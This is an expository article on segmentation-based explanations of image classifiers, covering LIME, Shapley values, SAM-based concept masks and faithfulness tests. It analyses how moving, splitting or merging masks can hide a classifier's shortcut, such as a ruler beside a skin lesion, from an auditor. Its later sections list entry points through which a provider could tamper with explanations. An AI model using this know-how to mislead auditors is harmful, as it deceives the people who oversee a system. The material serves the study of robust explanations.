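# Adversarial manipulation of segmentation-based explanations of image classifiers

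## What is a segmentation-based explanation, and how is it made?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set, such as "wolf" or "husky". Its output does not include reasons, and a segmentation-based explanation is one way to supply them afterwards. An algorithm called the segmenter divides the picture into regions. A second procedure, the explainer, scores each region by its contribution to the prediction. The user then sees the highest-scoring regions, often with the rest of the picture greyed out.

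The *explained model* is the classifier whose prediction needs explaining. A *mask* is the set of pixels that the segmenter assigns to one region, and an image's *partition* is the set of all its masks. The explainer gives each mask a number, called its *attribution score*. Other explanation methods score single pixels, but an image has tens of thousands of pixels, and a single one means little to a person.

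Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave an early demonstration that such explanations can help people spot a bad classifier. They deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so that it in effect detected snow. They then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment was small, and it worked because the explanations highlighted the regions the classifier was actually using.

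### One photograph, three steps

The explainer in that experiment was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Ribeiro and colleagues also ran it on a photograph of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network had labelled the photograph "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) divides LIME's work on an image into segmentation, perturbation and attribution, and the guitar photograph illustrates each step.

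First, the segmenter divides the photograph into *superpixels*, small regions of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. It uses no information about objects, so one superpixel may cover part of the guitar's neck, another a patch of fur, and another a little of both. The model being explained plays no part in the segmentation, which is complete before the model processes any altered pictures.

In the perturbation step, the explainer makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a different random selection of superpixels in each, and records the probability that the classifier gives to "electric guitar" for every copy. The attribution step then gives a superpixel a high score if the probability tends to fall when that superpixel is grey. The explanation for "electric guitar", limited to ten superpixels, highlighted the fretboard, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the fretboard was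 why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME explains each label separately, so the same photograph yielded different explanations for "acoustic guitar" and "Labrador".

A segmentation-based explanation describes why a classifier gave an image its label, using masks as the units of the explanation. A separate line of research studies why segmentation models draw outlines where they do. In that research, the mask is itself the output to be explained.

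### How LIME turns predictions into scores

Suppose the partition has $d$ masks. LIME describes each altered copy by a binary vector $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, in which $z_i = 1$ stands for a visible mask and $z_i = 0$ for a hidden one. The untouched photograph is the vector of all ones. Write $f(z)$ for the probability that the explained model gives to the chosen label on the copy that $z$ describes. LIME fits a linear function

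$$g(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

to these probabilities by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D(z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy with little hidden therefore counts for much, and a copy that is mostly grey for little. The function $g$ is a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the explained model, in this case only in the neighbourhood of one image. Its coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution score of mask $i$. To keep the display readable, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of masks with Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fit the remaining coefficients by least squares.

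They also name two limits. If the explained model is strongly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no linear surrogate that fits it. Masks also cannot express some kinds of behaviour. For example, a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which the presence or absence of a superpixel cannot capture.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For an image, the masks are the players and the predicted probability is the payoff. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ masks, and let $v(S)$ be the prediction when only the masks in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of mask $i$ is

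$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the prediction from adding mask $i$ to the masks in $S$. The fraction weights each $S$ so that $\phi_i$ is the average of that change over all orders of adding the masks.

For example, the guitar photograph could be divided into only two masks, the neck of the guitar and everything else. The classifier's prediction for "electric guitar" is 0.32 on the full picture; the other numbers here are invented. The prediction is 0.02 with both masks hidden, 0.20 with only the neck visible, and 0.10 with only the rest visible. The neck adds 0.18 if it appears first and 0.22 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. The rest of the picture adds 0.08 or 0.12, so its Shapley value is 0.10. The two values sum to 0.30, which is the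 full prediction minus the prediction with everything hidden.

That sum holds for any number of masks. In symbols, $\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n = f(x) - \phi_0$, where $f(x)$ is the prediction for the original image and $\phi_0$ is the baseline, the prediction with every mask hidden. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the SHAP family of explainers, call the property local accuracy. They combine it with two others. Missingness gives a feature that is absent from the input a score of zero, and consistency forbids a mask's score to fall when the model changes so that the mask contributes at least as much as before. They prove that, among explainers that add up one score per mask, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values, so LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction.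 If the weight of a copy with $|z|$ visible masks becomes

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)},$$

and the penalty on complexity disappears, the same regression does yield them. Lundberg and Lee call this variant Kernel SHAP.

The proof takes as given a payoff $v$ and a fixed rule for turning a binary vector into a picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of $v$ remains open and has consequences. For images, choosing $v$ largely means choosing what to paint over a hidden mask. Ribeiro and colleagues use grey, Telnoff and colleagues use black, and Lundberg and Lee describe a version that fills the hidden area with an average of neighbouring pixels. The rule for turning a vector into a picture includes the partition of the image. Shapley values therefore divide the credit fairly among the masks they are given, but guarantee nothing about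 where the borders of those masks run.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with every added mask, from four with two masks to more than a million with twenty. Explainers therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

### How superpixels form

Two superpixel algorithms recur in this literature. SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), from Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, groups pixels by colour and position together. The user chooses the number of superpixels, $k$. For an image of $N$ pixels the algorithm places $k$ starting centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, so that a picture of 320 by 240 pixels with 300 superpixels has a centre every 16 pixels. It then moves each centre to the smoothest spot among the nearest nine pixels,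 to avoid starting on an edge or on a noisy pixel. Each pixel joins the closest centre within reach, where closeness means

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}.$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour and $d_s$ is the distance on the image. The compactness setting $m$ balances the two. A large $m$ gives blocky superpixels, while a small $m$ gives irregular ones that follow the edges in the image more closely. SLIC then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and assigns the pixels again, repeating both steps about ten times in practice. Finally, it merges any pixels cut off from their superpixel into a neighbouring one.

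Quickshift, introduced in *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking* (Vedaldi and Soatto, 2008), treats each pixel as a point in a space of colour and position and estimates the density of points around it. According to the documentation of the VLFeat software library, the algorithm links each pixel to its nearest neighbour of higher density, which forms trees. It then removes every link longer than a threshold, and each group of pixels still connected is a superpixel. The user sets the threshold and the scale of the density estimate, but Achanta and colleagues note that Quickshift gives no direct control over the number or size of the superpixels. In both algorithms, the borders depend only on pixel colours, pixel positions and a few settings.

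### Faithfulness, and two tests for it

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what drives the model. Researchers can't measure this directly in a large network, so they use indirect tests. The *deletion test* starts from the complete image and hides the masks one at a time, from highest to lowest attribution score, while recording the prediction. If the scores are right, the probability of the label drops early. The *insertion test* starts from a fully hidden image and reveals the masks in the same order, and the probability should rise early. Researchers usually summarize each test by the area under the resulting curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

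Both tests check whether the high-scoring regions affect the prediction. Telnoff and colleagues add that the tests do not assess whether those regions mean anything to a human reader.

### From superpixels to concept masks

A superpixel seldom matches a nameable thing, such as a wheel or a lesion. A *concept mask* is meant to cover one. For years, making such masks required people to label examples by hand or settle for a fixed list of concepts. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) changed that in 2023 by outlining objects in arbitrary pictures. A user marks an object with a point, a box or a rough mask. SAM encodes the image and this prompt separately, and a decoder combines the two into a mask for a single object. To mask a whole picture, software can send many prompts, typically a grid of points, and collect the results.

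*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presented EAC, a method that replaces the superpixel algorithm with SAM. In the first of its three phases, SAM divides the image into a set of concept masks.

In the second phase, EAC builds a surrogate, because computing Shapley values on the explained model itself took more than 24 hours for one image. The surrogate has the form $f'(b) = f_{fc}(h(b))$, where $b$ is a binary vector marking which masks are visible, $h$ is a small network trained to imitate the explained model's internal features, and $f_{fc}$ is the explained model's final layer, copied unchanged. EAC trains $h$ on a sample of partly hidden versions of the image and the explained model's outputs on them, so the surrogate is valid only for that image. In the third phase, EAC estimates the Shapley value of each concept mask by running the surrogate on random combinations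 of masks, and it shows the user the masks with the greatest joint value. The scores therefore describe the surrogate, and they satisfy the sum property only approximately, because the surrogate is an imitation and the combinations are a sample.

Sun and colleagues tested EAC on a ResNet-50 classifier with two standard image collections, ImageNet and COCO. The table shows the area under the curve, as a percentage, for EAC and three other methods. DeepLIFT is an older method that traces a prediction backwards through the network and compares it with a reference input.

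| Explainer | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | COCO insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | COCO deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 83.4 | 83.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 76.6 | 79.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 75.2 | 78.2 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 64.5 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 20.1 |

EAC scores best on every test, beating the next best explainer by four to seven points on insertion but by less than two on deletion. These 2023 results do not isolate the benefit of concept masks, because the other explainers in the table used superpixels. In a further experiment that changed only the surrogate, a linear surrogate scored 78.1 on ImageNet insertion, compared with 81.8 for EAC's own, and 74.9 on COCO, compared with 87.1. Part of EAC's lead therefore probably comes from its surrogate. Six graduate students who compared the explanations side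 by side also mostly preferred EAC's.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that poorly identified concepts may lead to poor explanations, and that SAM, the segmenter, seemed to perform suboptimally in some visual domains in their preliminary trials. They end by warning that EAC could explain a prediction about a medical image with an unrelated concept, such as a cat or a train, or with "some subtle errors", and that this could mislead doctors with serious consequences. Their warning concerns misuse and mistakes, and does not mention an attacker who produces the errors on purpose.

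EAC finds concepts within a single picture, so it does not link a wheel in one photograph to a wheel in another. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, introduces HU-MCD, a method that looks for concepts that recur across a whole class. It runs SAM on 400 training images per class, keeps masks that cover at least 1 per cent of the picture, and passes each region through the explained model to get the model's internal features for that region. Regions with similar features form a cluster, and each cluster defines a set of directions in the model's feature space. HU-MCD then splits a new image's features into one part per concept and a remainder that no concept covers. Only a linear step separates these features from the *logit*, the raw class score that the network later converts into a probability, so each part's contribution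 can be calculated exactly, and the contributions add up to the logit.

One concept HU-MCD extracted for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, which suggests that the photographs often show somebody holding the frog. In a study with 41 participants, people matched a highlighted region to the correct one of five concepts 70 per cent of the time with HU-MCD and 43 per cent of the time with ACE, an older method that clusters superpixels. Grobrügge and colleagues list segmentation errors as one cause of incoherent concepts, but report that such concepts were infrequent in the study.

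In both methods, SAM returns regions without labels. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object in the image. One component estimates the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image. Each candidate detection also gets a score for how well it matches the phrase, assuming the concept is present, and its final score is this match score multiplied by the presence probability. Because SAM 3 accepts phrases, an explainer built on it could let a doctor request masks for "lesion" directly. A wrongly low presence estimate would also lower the final score of every candidate for that phrase. Both points are inferences from the design, not results from a tested explainer.

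Even without errors, a phrase does not determine exactly where a mask ends. Carion and colleagues give the example of "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. They collected annotations from three experts for their test images to allow for more than one valid reading.

### Measuring a change to an image or a mask

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an image, computed to alter a model's output and usually too faint for people to notice. The perturbation step in LIME is different, because it visibly greys out whole regions to measure how the model responds. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A common budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker move each brightness value by at most eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale used in digital images, or about 3 per cent of the range. The attacker has access to the model's internals in a *white-box attack*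 but not in a *black-box attack*. A *universal perturbation* is one fixed pattern that disturbs a model on many different images. Classifiers were the classic target, but researchers have attacked SAM and its successors, which are also neural networks, in the same way.

The standard measure of how much a mask has changed is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for masks that don't overlap to 1 for identical masks. For example, two masks of 100 pixels each with 80 pixels in common cover 120 pixels together, so their IoU is 0.67. IoU counts every pixel equally, whether or not the classifier's prediction depends on it.

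## Why does changing a mask change the explanation?

An explainer computes a mask's attribution score by hiding all the mask's pixels together and measuring the effect. If the mask's border moves, the explainer hides a different set of pixels and measures a different effect, even if the photograph, the explained model and its prediction stay the same. The size of the effect depends on how the model combines the evidence in the picture, and for the simplest kind of model a formula gives it exactly.

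### Moving a border

A linear model multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that LIME's scores approach fixed values as the number of altered copies grows. For a linear model, the value for mask $j$ is

$$w_j = \sum_{u \in M_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - r_u).$$

Here $M_j$ is the set of pixels in the mask, and $\lambda_u$ is the model's coefficient for pixel $u$. The pixel's brightness is $x_u$ in the original image and $r_u$ after LIME paints over it. Each term is one pixel's contribution, which is how much the prediction would fall if LIME painted over that pixel alone. The attribution score is the sum of these contributions.

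Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten digit, using a linear model whose coefficients grew towards the lower right corner. The scores from five runs of LIME matched the formula. One superpixel in that corner scored zero despite its large coefficients, because its pixels were already black and LIME was painting hidden areas black.

Shapley values for a linear model follow the same formula. Adding a mask changes the prediction by the same amount no matter which other masks are visible, so averaging over all orders gives that amount.

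If the border between two masks shifts, some pixels move from one mask to the other. With a fixed replacement colour, the summed contribution of those pixels moves from the first mask's score to the second's. All other scores and the total stay the same.

In an invented example, a 100-by-100-pixel photograph of skin shows a lesion beside a ruler, and a linear model scores the photograph for "malignant". The segmenter then slightly shifts the border between the ruler and the lesion, which moves 40 pixels with a combined contribution of 0.15 to the score from the ruler's mask to the lesion's.

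| Mask | Pixels before | Score before | Pixels after | Score after | IoU of the two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 700 | 0.45 | 660 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Lesion | 800 | 0.35 | 840 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Surrounding skin | 8,500 | 0.20 | 8,500 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A doctor shown the scores for the original masks would learn that the ruler mattered most, which is a good reason to distrust the classifier. With the new masks, the lesion has by far the highest score, so the same prediction looks medically sensible. Both sets of scores are correct for their masks and sum to 1.00, so checking the total would not reveal the change.

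The example works because the 40 pixels hold a third of the ruler's score in 6 per cent of its area. If the score were spread evenly over the ruler, moving 40 pixels would transfer less than 0.03, and the ruler would still lead by 0.42 to 0.38. The order reverses only when the transfer exceeds 0.05, half the gap between the two scores. With an even spread, that would take 78 pixels and reduce the ruler's IoU with its original mask to 0.89. The size of the border change needed to reverse the order therefore depends on how concentrated the contributions near the border are.

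Contributions can also be negative, because some pixels lower the prediction. If one area contributes 0.40 and its neighbour −0.38, separate masks show two strong, opposite effects, but a single mask over both scores 0.02 and makes the combined area look irrelevant.

The arithmetic is more complicated under LIME's default setting, which replaces each superpixel with its average colour. Moving a border changes the replacement colour on both sides, which changes the contributions even of pixels that stay in the same superpixel. For example, a linear model might respond only to the brightness of a plain white label on black cloth. If the label has a superpixel to itself, the average colour is white, so hiding it changes nothing and it scores zero. If the superpixel also includes an equal area of black cloth, the average is mid-grey, and the superpixel gets half the score that the label would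 get with black as the replacement. The total of the scores also changes, because the baseline image is different.

### Splitting and merging masks

A segmenter can also change the number of masks. Suppose it cuts the original ruler mask into three parts that contribute 0.15 each. The lesion still scores 0.35 and the surrounding skin 0.20, so a display of the top two masks shows the lesion and the skin. It omits the ruler, even though the ruler's parts add up to 0.45, more than either mask shown. LIME users usually see only the top five masks, according to Garreau and Mardaoui.

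Merging hides the ruler in another way. If the segmenter doesn't separate the ruler from the surrounding skin, the combined mask scores 0.65 and covers 92 per cent of the picture. The doctor can see that the classifier relied on something outside the lesion, but can't tell that it was a ruler.

Splitting also makes the scores noisier if the number of altered copies stays the same, because LIME has more scores to estimate from the same amount of data. In Garreau and Mardaoui's proof, the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the seventh power of the number of masks. This is a worst-case bound, so LIME may need far fewer copies in practice.

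### When regions count only together

In a linear model, cutting a mask into pieces divides its score among them without changing the total. This need not hold if the model's output depends on several regions together. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a simple case, a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. A superpixel that contains the whole shape scores 1, but if the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, each scores about $1/2^{p-1}$, provided that $\sigma$ is large enough for LIME to weight all copies almost equally.

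LIME shows or hides each superpixel with equal probability, and the detector responds only when all $p$ parts of the shape are visible. Among the copies that show a given part, on average one in $2^{p-1}$ also shows all the others. The Shapley value of each part is $1/p$, because the detector responds only once the last part is added, and each part is equally likely to be last.

| Masks sharing the shape | LIME score of each | LIME total | Shapley value of each | Shapley total |
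|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the score of the mask that held the whole shape drops from 1 to 1/2 even if only a very small part of the shape crosses the border. A single pixel is enough. The neighbouring mask's score rises from 0 to 1/2. Both masks could have an IoU of nearly 1 with their earlier versions.

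Shapley values always share out the whole prediction, but splitting an object into more masks can change how much of it that object receives. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for "boat" only if both a boat and water are visible. With one mask for each, both have a Shapley value of 1/2. If the segmenter cuts the boat into three parts, and the classifier returns 1 only when all three parts and the water are visible, each of the four masks gets 1/4. The boat's total rises to 3/4 and the water's value falls to 1/4. Cutting up the water instead would have favoured the water. Under LIME, each of the four masks scores about 1/8, so the boat's total falls to 3/8 and the water's score to 1/8, but the boat's share of the credit still rises from half to three quarters.

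### From simple models to real networks

A large network is neither a sum over pixels nor an all-or-nothing detector, so Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well the linear formula applies to such networks by replacing the formula's coefficients with *integrated gradients*. This method gradually fades the image into its painted-over version, averages the prediction's sensitivity to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel. They summed the results within each superpixel and compared the five highest-scoring superpixels with LIME's top five. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

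On 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for the deepest of the four networks tested. On 1,000 larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. A random choice would give about 0.05, and an index of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three superpixels out of five. Adding up pixel contributions is a good guide to LIME's ranking for small networks and a rough one for large ones. It is worse at predicting the scores themselves, which differed considerably. For a large network, the effect of moving a particular border has to be measured because it cannot be calculated from the formula.

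### Granularity as a setting

With a segmentation model such as SAM, the number and size of the masks depend on several settings. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, a version of LIME that makes these choices explicit. SAM often returns overlapping masks, such as one for a whole car and others for its doors and windshield. DSEG-LIME arranges them in a tree according to how much of one mask lies inside another. By default it scores only the top level, so the car counts as one region. If the user asks for a second level, it takes the highest-scoring masks, adds their parts and calculates the scores again. The user's choice of level decides whether the car gets one large score or several smaller ones.

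DSEG-LIME also discards every mask smaller than 500 pixels and later assigns any pixels without a mask to the nearest remaining one. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that filling the gaps makes the concepts less distinct. In the invented skin photograph, DSEG-LIME would keep the 700-pixel ruler if SAM returned it as one mask. If SAM returned only two halves of 350 pixels, DSEG-LIME would discard both and assign their pixels to the lesion or the surrounding skin. A modest segmentation error could therefore remove the ruler from the explanation. This follows from the published procedure, but Knab and colleagues did not test such a case.

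They compared SAM with four older segmenters on 100 ImageNet photographs, adjusting the settings so that each produced a similar number of masks, 21 on average. They combined each segmenter with four variants of LIME to explain the predictions of the network EfficientNetB4, and highlighted up to three masks per photograph. In one test, they hid the highlighted masks and checked whether the predicted class changed. It changed for 72 to 74 of the photographs with SAM, depending on the variant of LIME, compared with 39 or 40 with SLIC and 33 to 35 with Quickshift. Replacing SAM with either of these segmenters lowered the count by more than 30, while replacing the variant of LIME changed it by two at most.

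Part of that gap may arise because the SAM-based explanations covered more of the picture, and hiding a larger area is more likely to change a prediction. They covered 17 or 18 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for SLIC and 12 per cent for Quickshift. In the opposite test, which kept only the highlighted masks, the results were much closer. The classifier still predicted the original class for 73 to 77 photographs with SAM, 74 or 75 with SLIC and 77 to 79 with Watershed, another of the older algorithms. SAM's lead on the first test was also smaller with a ResNet-101 classifier, whose prediction changed for 50 to 56 photographs with SAM and 40 to 42 with SLIC.

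### Does the segmenter matter more than the explainer?

*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) examined this question more systematically. Published explainers usually come as complete packages, so comparing two of them cannot separate the effects of the segmenter, the sampling of altered copies and the scoring rule. Pihlgren and Främling separated these components and tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

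The masks were either squares in a 7 by 7 grid or segments produced by SLIC from 49 starting centres. The scoring rules included those of LIME and Kernel SHAP and two simpler ones, PDA and RISE. PDA scores a mask by how far the prediction falls on average when the mask is hidden, and RISE scores it by the average prediction when the mask is visible. Some combinations gave every pixel in a mask the same score, while others used soft borders and blended the scores of neighbouring masks.

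To judge the results, Pihlgren and Främling hid each photograph in steps, once starting with the least influential pixels and once starting with the most influential. They then subtracted the average prediction in the second run from the average in the first to get the symmetric relevance gain. The table shows this gain as a percentage, and higher is better.

| Scoring rule | Grid, uniform scores | SLIC, uniform scores | Grid, blended scores | SLIC, blended scores |
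|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 14.9 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

With uniform scores, moving from the grid to SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the best and worst scoring rules differ by at most 1.2 points. With blending, SLIC adds only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about as much as the choice of scoring rule. A fifth rule, CIU, can't be compared fairly here because it ran with fewer sampling methods. The number of altered copies had the largest effect. With random sampling, LIME's result rose from 6.8 with 50 copies to 25.8 with several thousand.

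Pihlgren and Främling caution that nobody knows how well their measure tracks an explanation's usefulness to people. Their experiments and those of Knab and colleagues are also limited as evidence about manipulation, because they replaced one segmenter with another, which changes nearly every mask at once. The results show that the partition substantially influences explanations of real classifiers, but not how much a shift of 40 pixels would change an explanation.

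There is some evidence that smaller changes matter too. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which proposes letting users select superpixels by hand, reports that accidental noise can greatly alter how superpixels form, and with them the areas that LIME marks as relevant, even though the noise is not aimed at any particular explanation.

### A shortcut that superpixels hid

A poor partition can make explanations of scanned documents worse. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 320,000 scans from RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They then ran LIME on test invoices, budgets and forms, three categories that the classifier often confused. They kept the classifier and the scoring rule the same and varied the segmenter, trying Quickshift, SLIC, a plain grid and the text boxes found by optical character recognition (OCR), software that locates and reads printed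 text.

| Segmenter | Consistency | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| OCR text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| OCR text boxes and one background mask | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

The consistency column gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two explanations put the masks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on the same document with the same masks, and changed only the random choice of which masks to hide. The column therefore measures sampling noise, not how the explanation responds to a change in the masks. The number of masks explains much of the difference in consistency. The 4×4 grid, which has only 16 masks, is the most consistent even though it ignores the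 layout of the page. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer grids, consistency fell from 0.843 with a 4×4 grid to 0.615 with a 30×10 grid.

Text boxes did best on both insertion and deletion. Quickshift did worst on insertion but beat the 4×4 grid on deletion, so the segmenters rank differently on the two tests. The treatment of the background evidently has a large effect on both tests. In the last two rows, adding a single mask for everything outside the text boxes cut the insertion result from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion result from 0.031 to 0.359.

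Telnoff and colleagues then looked for a known flaw in the collection. Many of its documents carry identification codes that differ between categories, and a classifier can learn to read the code instead of the content. Earlier work they cite found that this affects 25 to 50 per cent of predictions, and that covering the codes considerably reduces classifiers' accuracy. In 60 documents that they checked by hand, the explanation based on text boxes ranked the code first in 15. SLIC placed it among the top five masks in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10 its average rank was about 39, and in one document it was 71. Telnoff and colleagues' explanation is that codes are small, so SLIC tends to merge them with the surrounding paper and their contribution no longer stands out.

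Selecting the 15 documents by the text-box ranking, as Telnoff and colleagues did, somewhat favours text boxes in the comparison. A rank among many superpixels is also not directly comparable with a rank among fewer boxes. Still, someone who inspected only the top-ranked SLIC masks would have missed the code in 10 of these documents. An ordinary superpixel algorithm, with no attacker involved, produced the same kind of concealment as the merged ruler in the invented example.

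### Regrouping the data in a table

A deliberate attack on the units of an explanation exists for tabular data, where the features are columns such as age or income. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that wants to conceal its model's reliance on a protected feature from an auditor. The company prepares the data that the auditor uses to examine the model, and it changes how those data represent the feature without changing the model.

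Hwang and colleagues give the example of a person in a US census dataset for whom a model predicts whether income exceeds $50,000. Given exact ages, SHAP ranks age as the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. When they divided the age range into 12 equal intervals and replaced each age with the median age in its interval, the weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. The model was the same, and the scores still added up to the same decision. Their intuition is that an exact age can be rare in the data and so seem informative, while the interval that contains it is common.

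In the full attack, Hwang and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. Over 300 trials, they adjusted the interval boundaries to push age as far down the ranking as possible. The explanations had to agree with the model's original decisions at least as often as they did with equal intervals. On two census datasets, one on income and one on public health insurance, the attack pushed age further down than equal intervals in most settings. The drop in rank compared with using exact ages became smaller as the number of intervals grew, because the search became harder. Agreement with the original decisions ranged from 88.6 per cent with two intervals to about 94.6 per cent with seven on the income data, and from 94.4 to 97.4 per cent on the insurance data.

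Optimisation was not always necessary. On the insurance data, putting Black and White people into one category and everyone else into another brought the importance of race close to zero, and 98 per cent of the explanations still matched the original decisions. Hwang and colleagues also report that age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking, but that was in a separate experiment in which they retrained the model for every grouping.

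Grouping ages in a table and redrawing the segments of an image both change the units that the explainer scores without changing the explained model. But grouping ages gives the model less precise inputs, which is why some explanations no longer match the original decision. Redrawing segments leaves the original photograph intact, and the Shapley values still add up to the same prediction as long as the replacement colour is fixed. The image manipulation may therefore be harder to detect, but Hwang and colleagues' experiments cover only tables.

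## Where could an attacker interfere, and to what end?

An *entry point* is a stage where an attacker can alter the partition without changing the explained model. The attacker can interfere with the photograph, the segmenter's training, the choice of segmenter and its settings, or the masks, which usually stay in memory or in a file until the explainer reads them.

| Entry point | Access needed | Plausible actor | What stays unchanged | Trace left |
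|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image, before segmentation | Write access to the photograph | Whoever submits or stores photographs | The explained model and the segmenter | A photograph that differs from the original |
| The stored masks | Write access to the masks after segmentation | An employee or an intruder | The photograph, both models and the prediction | Masks that the segmenter does not return when run again |
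| The choice of segmenter, settings or text prompt | Control of the explanation software | The provider of the explained model | The photograph, the explained model and the prediction | At most, records of rejected options |
| The segmenter's training data or weights | A way to add training examples or distribute a model | The publisher of a dataset or a model | The explained model, and the masks on most images | Poisoned examples or altered weights, and a trigger pattern in the photograph |

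### How existing taxonomies classify such attacks

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) sorts attacks on explanations by what the attacker changes: the data, the explained model, both, or the explanation itself. None of the 25 works in its table of attacks targets a segmenter. *SoK* (Noppel and Wressnegger) distinguishes manipulation of the input, the model, and the whole system that produces predictions and explanations. The newest version of this scheme, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), adds manipulation of the dataset.

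By these definitions, altering the photograph is input manipulation. Editing the masks or choosing a convenient segmenter is system manipulation. It also resembles what Baniecki and Biecek call trust manipulation, in which the explanation procedure changes while the data and the explained model stay the same. A segmenter with altered weights is harder to classify, but it fits best under system manipulation because "the model" in both taxonomies means the explained model. This mapping is an inference from the definitions.

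In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications up to March 2024 and found little research on attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction. Attacks through the masks are of this kind.

### A provider facing an audit

Suppose a company sells a classifier for skin photographs. The classifier relies heavily on rulers, because doctors often placed one beside a malignant lesion in the training photographs. An auditor asks the company to explain 100 predictions. The company knows about the rulers and wants to keep selling its product.

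*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a situation adversarial when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. One example it gives of the opposite, a cooperative context, is a company that develops a skin cancer system with the doctors who use it. The company in the invented case could therefore cooperate with its doctors and still have a reason to mislead its auditor. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions are so ambiguous that a provider has many ways to influence them without detection, though their technical argument covers only tabular data.

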